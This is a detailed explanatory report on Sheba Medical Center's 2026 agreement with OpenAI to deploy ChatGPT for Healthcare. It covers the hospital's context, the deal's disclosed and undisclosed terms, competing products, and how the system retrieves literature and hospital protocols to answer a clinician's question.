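# Sheba Medical Center's agreement to deploy OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare

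## The hospital, OpenAI's health products and the basic terms

On 28 July 2026 Sheba Medical Center, Israel's largest hospital, announced that it would deploy ChatGPT for Healthcare, the workspace that the American AI company OpenAI offers to hospitals and other care organisations. It would be the first hospital outside the United States to do so, and the rollout would begin "in the coming months".

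### Sheba Medical Center

Sheba dates from 1948, the year of Israel's independence. Its 200-acre campus at Tel HaShomer, near Tel Aviv, has an acute care hospital, a children's hospital, a rehabilitation hospital and large maternity, cancer and heart centres. Hospitals across the region send it complex cases.

Sheba Medical Center says it has almost 2,000 beds and 10,000 health professionals, including 1,700 physicians and 2,740 nurses. It reports 430,000 inpatients, 1.6 million outpatients and 200,000 emergency room visits a year. These are the hospital's own rounded figures, not Health Ministry statistics, and they are probably a few years old, since they appear beside a note that Sheba's international accreditation runs through 2022. Elsewhere Sheba reports 1.9 million "patients treated annually". This figure most likely counts visits rather than different people, since it is close to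 the sum of the inpatient and outpatient figures and Israel has only about ten million people.

"Largest" refers to Sheba's number of beds. The Tel Aviv hospital that most Israelis call Ichilov reports over 1,500 beds in *About Tel Aviv Sourasky University Medical Center*. It also reports around 230,000 emergency visits a year, more than Sheba does.

The state owns and regulates Sheba. According to the Taub Center, a social policy research institute in Jerusalem, the hospital's employees are civil servants and its budget is part of the state budget. The government owns 19 of Israel's 44 general hospitals, and the health funds, the four non-profit insurers through which residents receive their care, own 12. The rest are independent non-profits, public benefit companies and limited companies. The state has 47% of general hospital beds, and Clalit, the largest health fund, has about 30%.

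It is a public sector short of people and beds. In *The Paradox of Israel's Healthcare System* (2025) the Taub Center compared Israel with the average for the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries:

| Per 1,000 people | Israel | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| Active physicians | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Nurses | 5.57 | 9.5 |
| General hospital beds | 1.76 | 3.18 |
| Psychiatric beds | 0.37 | 0.70 |

The gap in physicians is modest but is forecast to widen over the coming decade. The gap in nurses and general beds is much larger, with Israel at a little under 60% of the average for both. These shortages give a hospital reason to want products that might save its staff time.

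Sheba's standing varies by measure. Newsweek has placed it among the world's ten best hospitals for eight years running, which Sheba mentions in most of what it publishes about itself. But on the Health Ministry's 2025 index of internal medicine departments, Sheba had higher-than-average readmissions, while Rambam hospital in Haifa led the major centres, Ynetnews reported in *Wide gaps in hospital care quality across Israel, survey finds*. Readmission rates are a narrow measure, and a hospital that takes difficult referrals may do worse on them for that reason alone, but they are more direct evidence of what happened to patients than a reputation for innovation.

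### ARC and its AI Center

ARC (Accelerate, Redesign, Collaborate) is the part of Sheba responsible for the OpenAI project. Yitshak Kreiss, Sheba's director general, and Eyal Zimlichman, now its chief innovation and AI officer, set it up in 2019. According to *OpenAI picks Israel's Sheba as first hospital outside the U.S.*, an article in the Israeli business paper Calcalist, ARC lets start-ups test new technology inside the hospital, forms partnerships with health institutions abroad, and runs an investment platform with the venture firm TriVentures. Sheba Global, the hospital's international arm, presents ARC as the way to have a lasting effect on health care worldwide by 2030.

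ARC later added an AI Center. IBTimes UK reported in *Israel's ARC Launches Groundbreaking AI Center at Sheba Medical Center* that it opened as part of a package with Project K, an emergency department built around AI, and a training programme called the Sheba AI Academy. The center is responsible for deploying AI systems in the hospital's departments. Sheba credits it with medical imaging software, predictive analytics and SmartER, an ambient AI system that listens to consultations in the emergency department and drafts the clinical notes. Alon Agmon, the center's director of technology, led the planning for the OpenAI deployment, and the center will lead the rollout.

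This gives Sheba a team that has already taken AI products from trial into daily use, which many hospitals lack. The people running the deployment belong to ARC, whose purpose is to speed up the adoption of such products at Sheba and elsewhere. That isn't improper, but it gives ARC a stake in the project's success, which is relevant when reading its public statements about the project.

### What the technology consists of

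ChatGPT for Healthcare is built around a large language model, an AI system that writes answers to questions put in ordinary language. The developer first trains the model on a vast amount of text, gradually adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training on examples and on people's ratings of its answers makes it respond usefully to questions. When a doctor types a question, the model generates its reply a fragment at a time.

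One consequence that matters in a hospital is that a model can produce a false statement in the same fluent, confident prose as a true one, an error called a hallucination. Another is that the model's medical knowledge ends at the date its training stopped, so it will not include a guideline issued last month. It also will not include Sheba's internal protocol for treating sepsis unless someone published it.

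Retrieval is the usual remedy for the second problem and a partial one for the first. Suppose a doctor asks how soon to restart a blood thinner after a stroke. The software first searches a collection of documents, which may include journal articles, national guidelines and the hospital's own care pathways, and gives the model the passages that seem relevant along with the question. The model writes an answer that draws on those passages and cites them, so the doctor can check the sources. The search can still miss the right document, and the model can still misstate one that the search found.

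Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. If the hospital revises a protocol, it replaces the file, and the next answer can draw on the new version. Calcalist wrote that Sheba would integrate its protocols "into OpenAI's models", which sounds like training, but Sheba has said that OpenAI will not train its models on the hospital's data. Both descriptions would fit a system that looks up documents when a user asks a question.

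The electronic health record, the hospital's computer system for each patient's notes, test results and medications, is a different store of information. A doctor may know what usually follows a stroke, but she needs the record to find out that this patient's kidney function fell last week. A language model with no connection to the record has only the patient information that the clinician recognizes as relevant and types or pastes in. On 1 September 2026, five weeks after the Sheba announcement, OpenAI introduced a link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, a widely used American record system (*Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026). With it a clinician can ask, for instance, what has changed since a patient's last visit, and get a summary with references to the chart.

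An API is a connection through which a hospital's own software can send requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI lists it as a separate product from the ChatGPT workspace, where a person opens ChatGPT and types. With the API, a program sends the text and receives the reply, and the nurse or doctor using that program may never see the name ChatGPT. A hospital could use the API to build a tool that summarises every chart before the morning round. Companies such as Abridge and Ambience already use it in products that draft notes from recorded consultations. Sheba is to have both the workspace and the API.

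Clinical decision support, which long predates ChatGPT, is software that gives clinicians information or suggestions while they decide on diagnosis or treatment. Examples include pop-up warnings about harmful drug interactions and electronic reference works that doctors consult between patients. A language model that proposes possible diagnoses also counts, but one that drafts discharge letters or rewrites leaflets in simpler words mostly does not. ChatGPT for Healthcare does both kinds of work, so a single figure for how much a hospital uses it would be a poor measure of its influence on medical decisions.

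### Three products with similar names

OpenAI has three health products, and their names invite confusion.

| Product | User | Launch | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Patients and other consumers | 7 January 2026 for a small group of early users; 23 July 2026 for US adults | Making sense of one's own test results and records, preparing for appointments |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Hospitals and other care organisations | 8 January 2026 | Clinical questions, research, documents and administration, under the organisation's control |
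| ChatGPT for Clinicians | Individual clinicians in the United States | April 2026 | Clinical questions, literature reviews and drafting, in a personal account |

ChatGPT Health is OpenAI's health product for the public. Users can connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health and ask, for example, how their cholesterol is trending. OpenAI stated in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It began as a separate space within ChatGPT, but people with access had more than 70% of their health conversations outside that space. OpenAI therefore let users draw on their connected records anywhere in ChatGPT when it opened the product to American adults in July. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) also gave the product a slightly different name.

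ChatGPT for Clinicians is closer to what Sheba is getting. It also offers medical search with citations, and Optometry Times, in *New version of ChatGPT launches for clinicians* (2026), reported that it is free for verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. But individuals sign up for it themselves, whereas an organisation manages ChatGPT for Healthcare centrally for its clinicians, administrators and researchers, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. Israeli doctors could not have signed up at launch, because users need an American provider number and a licence that an outside service can verify, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians*. OpenAI plans to extend access to other countries.

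Some reports of the Sheba agreement name the wrong product. Calcalist wrote that it covers models "including ChatGPT Health", and described these as available at a limited number of American hospitals. Israel Desks, in *OpenAI selects Sheba Medical Center as first non-US hospital*, also listed ChatGPT Health among tools that help clinicians make medical decisions. Both descriptions fit ChatGPT for Healthcare, the name used in Sheba's announcement and in *OpenAI inks 1st hospital deal outside US* from Becker's Hospital Review. ChatGPT Health, the consumer version, had opened to the American public only five days earlier, which may have contributed to the confusion.

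Confusing ChatGPT Health with ChatGPT for Healthcare can lead readers to the wrong evidence. A test of the advice ChatGPT Health gives parents at home provides little evidence about how well ChatGPT for Healthcare works for a cardiologist who uses it with the hospital's protocols. The privacy terms of a consumer account also differ from those of a hospital contract.

### The January launch and the meaning of "first"

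When OpenAI (2026) introduced ChatGPT for Healthcare on 8 January, it named eight American institutions that were already rolling it out. HCA Healthcare, AdventHealth and Baylor Scott & White Health are large hospital groups. The other five are Stanford Medicine Children's Health, Boston Children's Hospital, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and the University of California, San Francisco.

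The eight vary in type and size. Memorial Sloan Kettering is a specialist cancer center in New York, while HCA is a commercial chain with well over a hundred hospitals. Boston Children's had already worked with a custom system built on OpenAI's technology and saw the new product as a way to reach more of its staff. OpenAI gave no user numbers for any of them, so "rolling out" could mean anything from a pilot in one department to accounts for everybody.

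Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, told Fierce Healthcare, for *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare*, that it was uncertain whether OpenAI's applications would prove safe and effective over time. OpenAI had pointed to more than 260 physicians who had reviewed over 600,000 of its models' answers. Bonis thought that might be far too little review to catch the range of gross and subtle errors such systems can make. His company sells a competing decision support tool, so he is not a neutral party, but his objection is sound because rare errors take a great many cases to find.

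Sheba is the first abroad to adopt one product in one kind of institution, a little over six months after the American launch. Clinicians at another health provider abroad had already used OpenAI's models. In its January announcement, OpenAI cited a study from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians had used an assistant built on those models during routine visits. Sheba was also not among the seven launch partners that OpenAI named for the September health record connection, all of which were American and came from the original eight.

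OpenAI has also kept changing the product since Sheba signed up for it. On 16 November 2026, in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, OpenAI announced agents that can operate other healthcare software themselves, which goes well beyond answering questions with citations. The version Sheba's staff eventually use may therefore differ considerably from the one the first American hospitals received in January.

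## What Sheba and OpenAI agreed, and what they have not disclosed

Almost everything public about the agreement comes from one press release, which Sheba Medical Center published on 28 July 2026. Neither side has published the contract. OpenAI does not appear to have made its own announcement. Its only public comments are a short statement to the Israeli press and a quotation in Sheba's release from Orian English, its go-to-market leader (roughly, head of sales) for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

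The release is good evidence that an agreement exists, because a state hospital is unlikely to invent a contract with a company it names, and OpenAI would not have supplied a quotation for an announcement it disputed. It is much weaker evidence of how the product will perform, because Sheba wrote it before the rollout began and its descriptions of faster decisions and less paperwork are expectations.

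Much of the press coverage, including i24NEWS's *OpenAI to deploy clinical AI platform at Sheba Medical Center* and a report in Becker's Hospital Review, summarised the release without independently confirming it. Two Israeli outlets, Calcalist and the Russian-language site NEWSru.co.il, in *Израильская больница первой за пределами США получила доступ к медицинским моделям OpenAI* (2026), added that a delegation from Sheba would visit OpenAI's headquarters in August to meet senior executives. They also reported that Sheba teams would follow new models during their development, attend OpenAI's events and build applications for the hospital's own use. The two reports are very similar, use the same wrong product name, and probably rest on the same briefing. Only Calcalist named Nate Gross, OpenAI's head of health, as the person with whom Sheba signed.

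### What each side gives

Sheba's physicians, nurses, researchers and other staff are to get access to ChatGPT for Healthcare. Clinicians will be able to use it through the "hospital network and mobile devices". "Network" more likely means the hospital's computer network, since it appears next to "mobile devices", although Becker's seems to have taken it to mean a group of hospitals. Phone access could matter a good deal, because a doctor on a ward round often has no free computer nearby.

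Sheba will also be able to add its clinical protocols, care pathways and policy documents to the product and use it for administrative work. It will get early access to OpenAI's newest models through the API, for research alongside its existing AI systems.

In return, Sheba will give OpenAI feedback, research and what it calls real-world clinical insights, but it has not defined any of the three. Feedback could be a doctor marking an answer as wrong, or a regular meeting with OpenAI's engineers. Clinical insights could be doctors' opinions about which questions matter, or statistics on what thousands of staff ask. Sheba has promised that OpenAI will not train models on its data, but the hospital could still contribute in many other ways.

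Most of what Sheba announced is part of the standard ChatGPT for Healthcare product. The table compares Israeli accounts of the agreement with the general offer OpenAI described at the US launch in January.

| What Sheba is to get | In OpenAI's general offer of January 2026? |
|---|---|
| Answers that cite medical literature, with journals and dates | Yes |
| Use of the hospital's own protocols and policies | Yes, through links to Microsoft SharePoint and other systems |
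| Help with letters, summaries and other paperwork | Yes, with shared templates |
| No training of models on the hospital's data | Yes |
| Use of the API | Yes, as a separate product |
| Early access to new models | Not mentioned |
| A part in product development (Calcalist) | Not mentioned |

Sheba's agreement differs from other hospitals' in giving it early access and a closer relationship with the people who build the product. Any hospital that buys ChatGPT for Healthcare can connect its own protocols, so that feature does not distinguish Sheba from Cedars-Sinai or Boston Children's. PYMNTS, in *Hospitals Follow Banks' Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026), nonetheless treated the use of Sheba's protocols as the more consequential part of the deal. It compared hospitals with banks, which found a general AI model of little use if it ignored their lending policies and compliance rules.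 PYMNTS may be right about daily work on the wards.

Sheba and Calcalist describe early access differently, and the difference matters for patients. Sheba tied it to research through the API. Calcalist wrote that physicians would be able to test new clinical tools before OpenAI released them more broadly. A doctor who consults an unreleased model about a current patient might put that patient at risk, whereas a researcher who runs it on old, anonymised cases puts nobody at risk. Sheba's narrower wording is the better guide because it is first-hand, though the contract could allow both uses.

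The reports also differ on Sheba's role in product development. Calcalist reported that the Sheba teams take part in it, while NEWSru.co.il wrote only that they would become acquainted with its various stages. Taking part would give Sheba some say in what OpenAI builds, rather than just a preview of it.

### Terms that are not public

Hospitals and their suppliers often keep commercial terms private, so the missing details are not suspicious. But they limit what an outsider can conclude, some of them severely.

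Neither side has disclosed the price. On its help page for the product, OpenAI refers large hospitals to its sales team. Sheba may be paying the usual rate, or it may have a discount in exchange for its feedback and its usefulness as the first customer abroad. The price is of some interest to Israeli taxpayers because Sheba's budget is part of the state budget. The length of the contract and what would happen when it ends are also unknown. If Sheba's teams spend two years building applications on OpenAI's models, moving to another supplier could be expensive.

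Sheba and OpenAI also have not disclosed how many people will get accounts. "Physicians, nurses, researchers, and staff" could mean all of Sheba's roughly 10,000 health professionals, or several hundred people spread among those groups. Readers will need the number to interpret any later usage figures, since a thousand weekly users would be a strong result among 1,500 account holders but a poor one among 10,000.

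Sheba has not named a model version, promising only OpenAI's "most advanced" models. In January the product ran on GPT-5.2, and in November OpenAI announced improved clinical answers. Published tests of one version may therefore be a poor guide to the version Sheba's doctors use on a given day. OpenAI lets customers choose where it stores their data and manage their own encryption keys, but Sheba has not disclosed what it chose.

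Perhaps the most important undisclosed detail for clinicians is whether ChatGPT for Healthcare will connect to the hospital's electronic health record, which Sheba's release does not mention. Calcalist described clinicians submitting case descriptions, which sounds like typing or pasting. OpenAI introduced an optional connection to Epic in September, which a customer's administrator has to switch on. It is not public whether Sheba could use that connection or would need to build its own through the API.

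Sheba is to provide OpenAI with research, but neither side has disclosed whether OpenAI may review a paper before publication, ask for a delay or keep some findings confidential. Both would benefit from a favourable result. If Sheba found that its doctors made worse decisions with the product, publishing that would be awkward because OpenAI gives the hospital early access to new models. The two organisations could easily commit in public to letting Sheba's researchers publish whatever they find, which would make any favourable results more believable.

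### In what sense Sheba is first

In the same release, Sheba called the project the first international deployment of OpenAI's healthcare platform and called itself OpenAI's first international hospital partner. It also described the rollout as one of the first large-scale deployments of advanced generative AI across an entire hospital.

The narrowest of these claims, about the platform, seems correct. All eight institutions OpenAI named at the January launch were American, and no earlier foreign hospital customer for ChatGPT for Healthcare is publicly known.

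Calling Sheba the first international hospital *partner* needs more care. Penda Health in Kenya is no counterexample, since it runs clinics and used a different product. A network in India is a harder case. OpenAI's *10BedICU* describes an initiative that sets up intensive care units in Indian government hospitals and links more than 200 of them, across nine states, through a shared record system. 10BedICU used OpenAI's API to develop three tools for that system:

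- CARE Discharge Summary condenses long patient records when a patient leaves. The network was piloting it in 50 hospitals.
- CARE Device Connect reads the screens of older bedside monitors through a camera and enters the numbers into the record. 10BedICU was working with the state of Karnataka on a pilot in 43 hospitals.
- CARE Scribe turns spoken consultations into record entries, in English, Hindi, Malayalam or Bengali. A palliative care centre in Kerala was testing it.

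OpenAI's account of this work is undated, but the tools ran on GPT-4, a much older model than the one behind the January launch. Staff in dozens of hospitals outside the United States had therefore probably worked with output from OpenAI's models well before Sheba signed. Sheba's claim is still true if "hospital partner" means a hospital that contracts with OpenAI directly, because 10BedICU is a separate organisation that works with hospitals. That is a reasonable meaning, but readers were mistaken if they took the headlines to mean that no foreign hospital had used OpenAI's technology before.

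The broadest claim covers generative AI from any company. "One of the first" is loose enough to be hard to refute, but others were clearly earlier. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that built an assistant on Qwen3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The hospital ran the assistant on its own computers, inside its Epic record system. After a month's pilot with 28 physicians, it opened the assistant to the whole hospital, and 1,028 people used it over the next five months. That assistant was already linked to patient records, and Sheba has not yet announced such a link for ChatGPT for Healthcare.

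Sheba may not be the first hospital in its metropolitan area to deploy a clinical AI platform. Liat Nadai Arad runs iNextData, the data and innovation unit at Ichilov hospital in Tel Aviv. When Sheba's planned platform was described at a health conference in November 2026, she replied that Ichilov had deployed such a system more than a year earlier, according to ynet's *קודם תפענחו לבד, ואז תפנו ל-AI*.

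As of early December 2026, Sheba appears to be the only hospital outside the United States to have announced a ChatGPT for Healthcare contract, which makes the deployment more valuable to both Sheba and OpenAI. Another hospital may have signed without publicity.

### What OpenAI gains

In January OpenAI described health care as one of the fastest-growing business markets for AI. Its listed customers were American, and its product was designed around HIPAA, the American health privacy law. OpenAI's sales staff can now point to Sheba, a large foreign hospital, when a hospital in Paris or Singapore asks whether anyone outside the American system has tried the product.

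Sheba suits the purpose well because it is large, hospital executives abroad recognise its name, and it has its own AI team to deal with technical problems. ARC also has long-standing relationships with hospitals around the world, so if the project goes well, many possible customers will hear of it from a fellow hospital rather than from OpenAI.

Sheba's feedback could also be useful to OpenAI. The hospital follows Israeli guidelines, deals with health funds instead of American insurers, and presumably has many internal documents in Hebrew. One of the templates in OpenAI's January launch helps with prior authorisation, the American procedure in which a doctor asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. Israeli doctors will want different templates. OpenAI could discover some of these differences in its own tests, but staff using the product at work will find more.

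OpenAI also competes for doctors with OpenEvidence, an American application that answers clinicians' questions about diagnosis and treatment. Avi Tsur, chief medical officer of ARC and its AI Center, told the November conference that about half of American physicians use OpenEvidence, and that it had probably spread among doctors faster than any application in history. PYMNTS reported that Cedars-Sinai and Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group that already works with Sheba on another AI project, were taking the same approach with OpenEvidence that Sheba is taking with OpenAI. Cedars-Sinai was also one of the first eight institutions to adopt ChatGPT for Healthcare, so a hospital can evidently use both. Nothing public suggests that Sheba has promised OpenAI exclusivity.

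Older suppliers of medical reference works are moving in the same direction. Wolters Kluwer, whose chief medical officer had doubted OpenAI's safety evidence in January, now has an AI version of UpToDate, an electronic reference work that doctors have used for decades. In November the company agreed to pay up to $100 million for AgileMD, as Pennic (2026) reported in *Wolters Kluwer Acquires AgileMD for Up to $100M*. AgileMD's software puts care pathways inside the health record and includes eCART, a system, cleared by American regulators, that monitors patients for signs that their condition is getting worse. The purchase in effect gives Wolters Kluwer a place in the record, where OpenAI has been building connections. This competition is useful for hospitals, and it gives OpenAI a reason to sign prominent customers early, before they choose another product.

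### What Sheba and ARC gain

Sheba's stated reasons for the agreement are clinical. Eyal Zimlichman, its chief innovation and AI officer, said in the release that the product would find the best available evidence in seconds, reduce administrative work and burnout, and leave clinicians more time for patients. These are serious aims in a country short of nurses and hospital beds, and there is no reason to doubt that the hospital holds them.

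ARC also has a business interest. The Globes article *שיבא מוכר את פעילות החדשנות הגלובלית בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* gave ARC's own figures for its Israeli operation: more than 130 start-ups supported, a combined portfolio value of about $6.7 billion, and eight companies that had reached an exit, which lets early investors cash out. Dozens of these companies came out of the centre itself. Globes also described ARC's method as one of its leading products. Other hospitals came to Sheba to learn how to set up an innovation centre, and in 2023 Sheba began to charge for this through an arm called ARC Global. Its partner was the consulting firm Deloitte, which Sheba expected to add services such as cybersecurity and tax advice.

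On 22 October 2026, less than three months after the OpenAI announcement, Sheba announced that it was selling ARC Global to Redesign Health, an American firm that creates and finances health care companies. Globes reported that Sheba would receive tens of millions of dollars immediately and remain a shareholder. As with the OpenAI agreement, the full terms are not public. Avner Halperin, ARC's chief executive, told Globes that ARC had proposed finding an international partner because it wanted to concentrate on its work in Israel and had limited ability to raise and set up investment funds.

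The American trade press called the same transaction a merger. "Sale" and "merger" are both fair descriptions, since Sheba takes cash and keeps shares. *Redesign Health Merges with Sheba Medical Center's ARC Global* (Pennic, 2026) reported that the combined company had also agreed to buy AVIA, an American network that advises hospitals on digital technology, subject to regulatory approval. Together the three would reach more than 100 health systems on five continents. They plan to develop AI tools and companies inside hospitals, which would keep a share of the ownership.

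As far as anyone has reported, the transaction does not transfer the OpenAI project to Redesign Health. Globes wrote that Sheba keeps full ownership of the Israeli innovation centre and of its holdings in the centre's start-ups, and mentioned no link with OpenAI. The AI Center leading the rollout therefore most likely stays with Sheba too.

Sheba's two most senior advocates of AI, however, will both have roles in the combined company, which helps other hospitals adopt new technology and which Sheba will partly own. Zimlichman, the main voice for the OpenAI project in the July release, is to be vice chairman. Yitshak Kreiss, Sheba's director general, will help steer the company's network of health systems. Pennic also reported that ARC's centre at Sheba would remain the company's flagship site for clinical testing. In July Sheba had already presented its OpenAI deployment as "a model for health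 systems globally".

Sheba may still report what happens accurately. People who build things usually believe in them, and hospitals with no stake in innovation rarely run large experiments with it. But Sheba would now lose more than the price of the software if the rollout disappointed, so results with published methods, ideally from researchers outside ARC, deserve more weight than statements from its executives.

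### The tools doctors already use

Hospitals also have a less commercial motive, which is that their doctors are using AI whether or not the hospital has bought any. OpenAI used this as a selling point in January, writing that many clinicians had to rely on their own tools because their organisations were slow to adopt AI. By April the company was claiming that millions of health professionals used ChatGPT for their work and that clinicians' use had more than doubled in a year, as reported in Neowin's *OpenAI launches 'ChatGPT for Clinicians' to streamline medical workflows*. These are a vendor's figures, and they count someone who asks ChatGPT to polish an email the same as someone who asks about a drug dose. But there is little doubt that clinicians' use is growing. Tsur described the spread of AI into doctors' work as very deep, including inside hospitals.

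Tsur gave no figure for Sheba, and there seems to be no public count of how many of its doctors use OpenEvidence, a personal ChatGPT account or another AI tool. If the share is similar to the American one, Sheba was choosing in July between hospital-managed and unmanaged AI.

When a doctor pastes a patient's history into a personal account, the hospital has no contract with the company that receives it and no record of what the doctor asked or what answer came back. In a managed workspace, the hospital can decide who has access, log what they do, and supply its own protocols. This is probably the strongest argument for the agreement that doesn't depend on the product improving diagnoses.

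It works only if staff switch. A doctor who likes OpenEvidence and finds the hospital's product slower will keep using OpenEvidence, perhaps on the same phone. Existing use also makes the rollout's effect harder to measure. If half the doctors on a ward already consult one AI tool, giving them another will probably change less than introducing AI to a ward that had none, and a simple before-and-after comparison would not show how much use of the older tool the new one had replaced.

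### From July to December 2026

Neither organisation seems to have reported on the August visit to OpenAI's headquarters, though it may well have taken place. OpenAI added features to ChatGPT for Healthcare in September and November, but did not mention Sheba in what it published about them. The October sale of ARC Global, the largest public event at ARC in these months, concerned a different part of the organisation.

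The closest thing to an update on the rollout came from Tsur at the November conference. Asked how far AI was already reducing workloads and waiting times, Tsur said Sheba was starting to deploy an AI-based clinical platform broadly throughout the hospital, with a study alongside it. The platform would summarise visits for doctors, nurses and patients, write admission summaries and discharge letters, and help with medical reasoning using the patient's full clinical context. Tsur also said that Sheba, like Ichilov and leading centres abroad, was adding a layer to connect such tools securely to patient records.

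Tsur did not name OpenAI or ChatGPT in ynet's account, so it does not confirm that ChatGPT for Healthcare has arrived at Sheba. The timing does fit "the coming months", and the AI Center, where Tsur is chief medical officer, is responsible for the OpenAI rollout. OpenAI's list of uses also includes help with medical reasoning and discharge letters. But the platform includes ambient AI as well. In its January description of ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI left that to companies that build on the API, and Sheba already has its own ambient system, SmartER.

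Several arrangements would fit what Tsur described. ChatGPT for Healthcare could be one component of a larger platform. Sheba could have built the platform itself using OpenAI's models through the API, in which case its doctors might never open ChatGPT. Or another supplier could have provided the platform, with the OpenAI project running separately. Tsur also spoke as though the work was just beginning. As of early December 2026, neither Sheba nor OpenAI appears to have publicly confirmed that any clinician at the hospital is using ChatGPT for Healthcare.

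## How ChatGPT for Healthcare answers a clinician's question

OpenAI publishes sample questions to show clinicians what they might ask. In one, from *ChatGPT for Healthcare* (2026), a neurologist describes a 79-year-old man who had an ischemic stroke two years ago, when a blocked artery cut off blood to part of his brain. The stroke left him with few lasting problems, but he now reports that his memory is getting worse. He has lost his phone and become more irritable, though he still manages most daily activities. The neurologist asks whether this should raise suspicion of dementia or fits normal ageing better, and requests a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, with reasons for and against each.

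Doctors usually use the word dementia only for a decline that interferes with daily life, so this man may have something milder. His symptoms could be due to damage from the stroke, early Alzheimer's disease, depression or a new medication.

### Signing in and asking

The neurologist signs in through the hospital's usual login. Her role determines what she can do next, because the hospital's administrators choose which functions each group of staff gets. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, the product's help page, they can turn on medical literature search for everybody or only for groups such as clinicians. A colleague outside those groups could type the same question and get an equally fluent reply that isn't based on a literature search. Sheba plans to give access to researchers and other staff as well as clinicians, so it will need to tell users which version they have.

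When the clinician types her question, the model has only the patient information she includes, unless the hospital has connected its patient records. OpenAI's sample question doesn't mention medications, yet several common drugs, including some for sleep, allergies and overactive bladders, can impair an older person's memory. A good answer would include checking the patient's drug list rather than going straight to Alzheimer's disease.

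The wording of a question can also influence the answer. Another of OpenAI's samples shows this, probably by accident. A 28-year-old woman has discomfort in one knee, tightness in the calf and soreness in the chest wall after a long trip and more exercise than usual. The clinician asks how to tell a common knee complaint from muscle strain, inflamed rib cartilage and stress, all of which are fairly harmless. But calf and chest symptoms after long travel can also mean that a blood clot has formed in the leg and moved to the lungs, which can be fatal. The clinician does ask for a prioritised list of diagnoses, so the model could still raise that possibility.

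### Searching the medical literature

When a clinician asks a clinical question, ChatGPT for Healthcare searches peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and public health sources. It selects the sources itself, so the clinician doesn't have to choose a database or set filters. This saves time but makes it hard to know what the search left out. A medical librarian, by contrast, could show the clinician the search terms and the number of papers they found. OpenAI's help page does not explain how the system ranks the results.

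An answer can leave out a relevant paper for several reasons. The collection may not include it. Researchers write about this patient's problem under several names, among them "post-stroke dementia" and "vascular cognitive impairment", and a search that favours one may rank papers using the other too low to reach the model. The system may also have only the abstract, when an important detail, such as a trial's exclusion of patients over 75, is in the full text. OpenAI tells users that some of the journal articles ChatGPT cites require a subscription. Clinicians can supply a paper and ask about its methods and results.

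The product can also search more general web pages, but only those in OpenAI's own index. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* says that healthcare workspaces do not send queries to outside search providers such as Bing. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why hospitals are betting on ChatGPT for Healthcare*, Robert Purinton, chief AI officer of the hospital group AdventHealth, described this as a safeguard because a system with no connection to the live internet is less likely to expose patient data. But an index can lag behind the web, so it may not yet include a safety warning issued the same morning.

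A slower mode, deep research, answers broader questions by reviewing many studies and guidelines and writing a report with citations. It would suit a neurologist revising her department's approach to memory problems after stroke better than one who is seeing a patient.

### Searching the hospital's own documents

OpenAI pairs the neurologist's question with a second one about the recommended first evaluation of an older adult with new memory problems after a stroke. The clinician tells the system to use the hospital's approved pathway "if available" and to link to the relevant sections. The answer should cover warning signs, screening tests, blood tests and when to order a scan. It should also cover the patient's medications and what relatives have noticed, which were not in the first question.

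To make this possible, a hospital connects its document store, such as Microsoft SharePoint. An illustration on OpenAI's website shows a SharePoint file named "Neurology_Care_Pathway_v2.pdf". There was presumably a version 1, and there may be a version 3 stored elsewhere. If two versions are in the connected folder, the search may return the older one, and the answer will then present a superseded rule as hospital policy. That could be worse than finding nothing, because staff have good reason to trust their own hospital's protocols.

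The remedy is mostly to give each protocol an owner, a date and a single current copy, and to keep old copies outside the folders that the system searches. Copies inside the software also need attention. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026) describes synced connectors, which store an indexed copy of a source in advance. That copy can be out of date until the next sync.

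If the search fails to find an existing hospital pathway, the model can still write a sensible answer from the general literature. The missing link to a hospital document may be the only sign that anything went wrong. The connection also keeps existing SharePoint permissions, so two doctors could get different answers because only one of them can open the neurology folder. Hospitals need those permissions for confidential files but have little reason to restrict clinical protocols in the same way.

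### Why this is retrieval and not training

Calcalist's phrase about integrating Sheba's protocols "into OpenAI's models" is most likely loose wording for this kind of connection to documents.

Developers can fine-tune a finished model by training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning works well for teaching a model a style or format, but it is a poor way to store a sepsis protocol because the model keeps no separate copy of the text. The model might give a slightly wrong dose, and it could not link to the page the dose came from. If the hospital changed the dose, it would have to train the model again. Administrators also could not hide a protocol from one group of users.

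Retrieval systems commonly split each document into passages and convert each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The system converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model. OpenAI's connection to SharePoint works on the same principle, though the details may differ.

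OpenAI's API offers fine-tuning, so Sheba's programmers could in theory fine-tune a private version of a model on the hospital's protocols. Sheba has announced no such plan, and it would fit badly with the hospital's promise that OpenAI will not train models on its data. Calcalist mentioned recommendations tailored to Israeli practice as a future possibility, but Sheba could provide these without fine-tuning by adding Israeli guidelines to the documents that the system searches.

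Retrieval makes responses more likely to reflect the hospital's approved standards, but it can't ensure that they do. Sheba Medical Center therefore goes too far in its release when it promises that integrating protocols will ensure this.

### The answer, its citations and the doctor's check

At the January launch, OpenAI illustrated the neurologist's case with a table of possible diagnoses, each with a likelihood and sources. The table is convenient for a doctor, but she should be careful with the likelihoods. They are most likely the model's own estimates, generated like the rest of the text, rather than results from a risk calculator tested on thousands of stroke patients.

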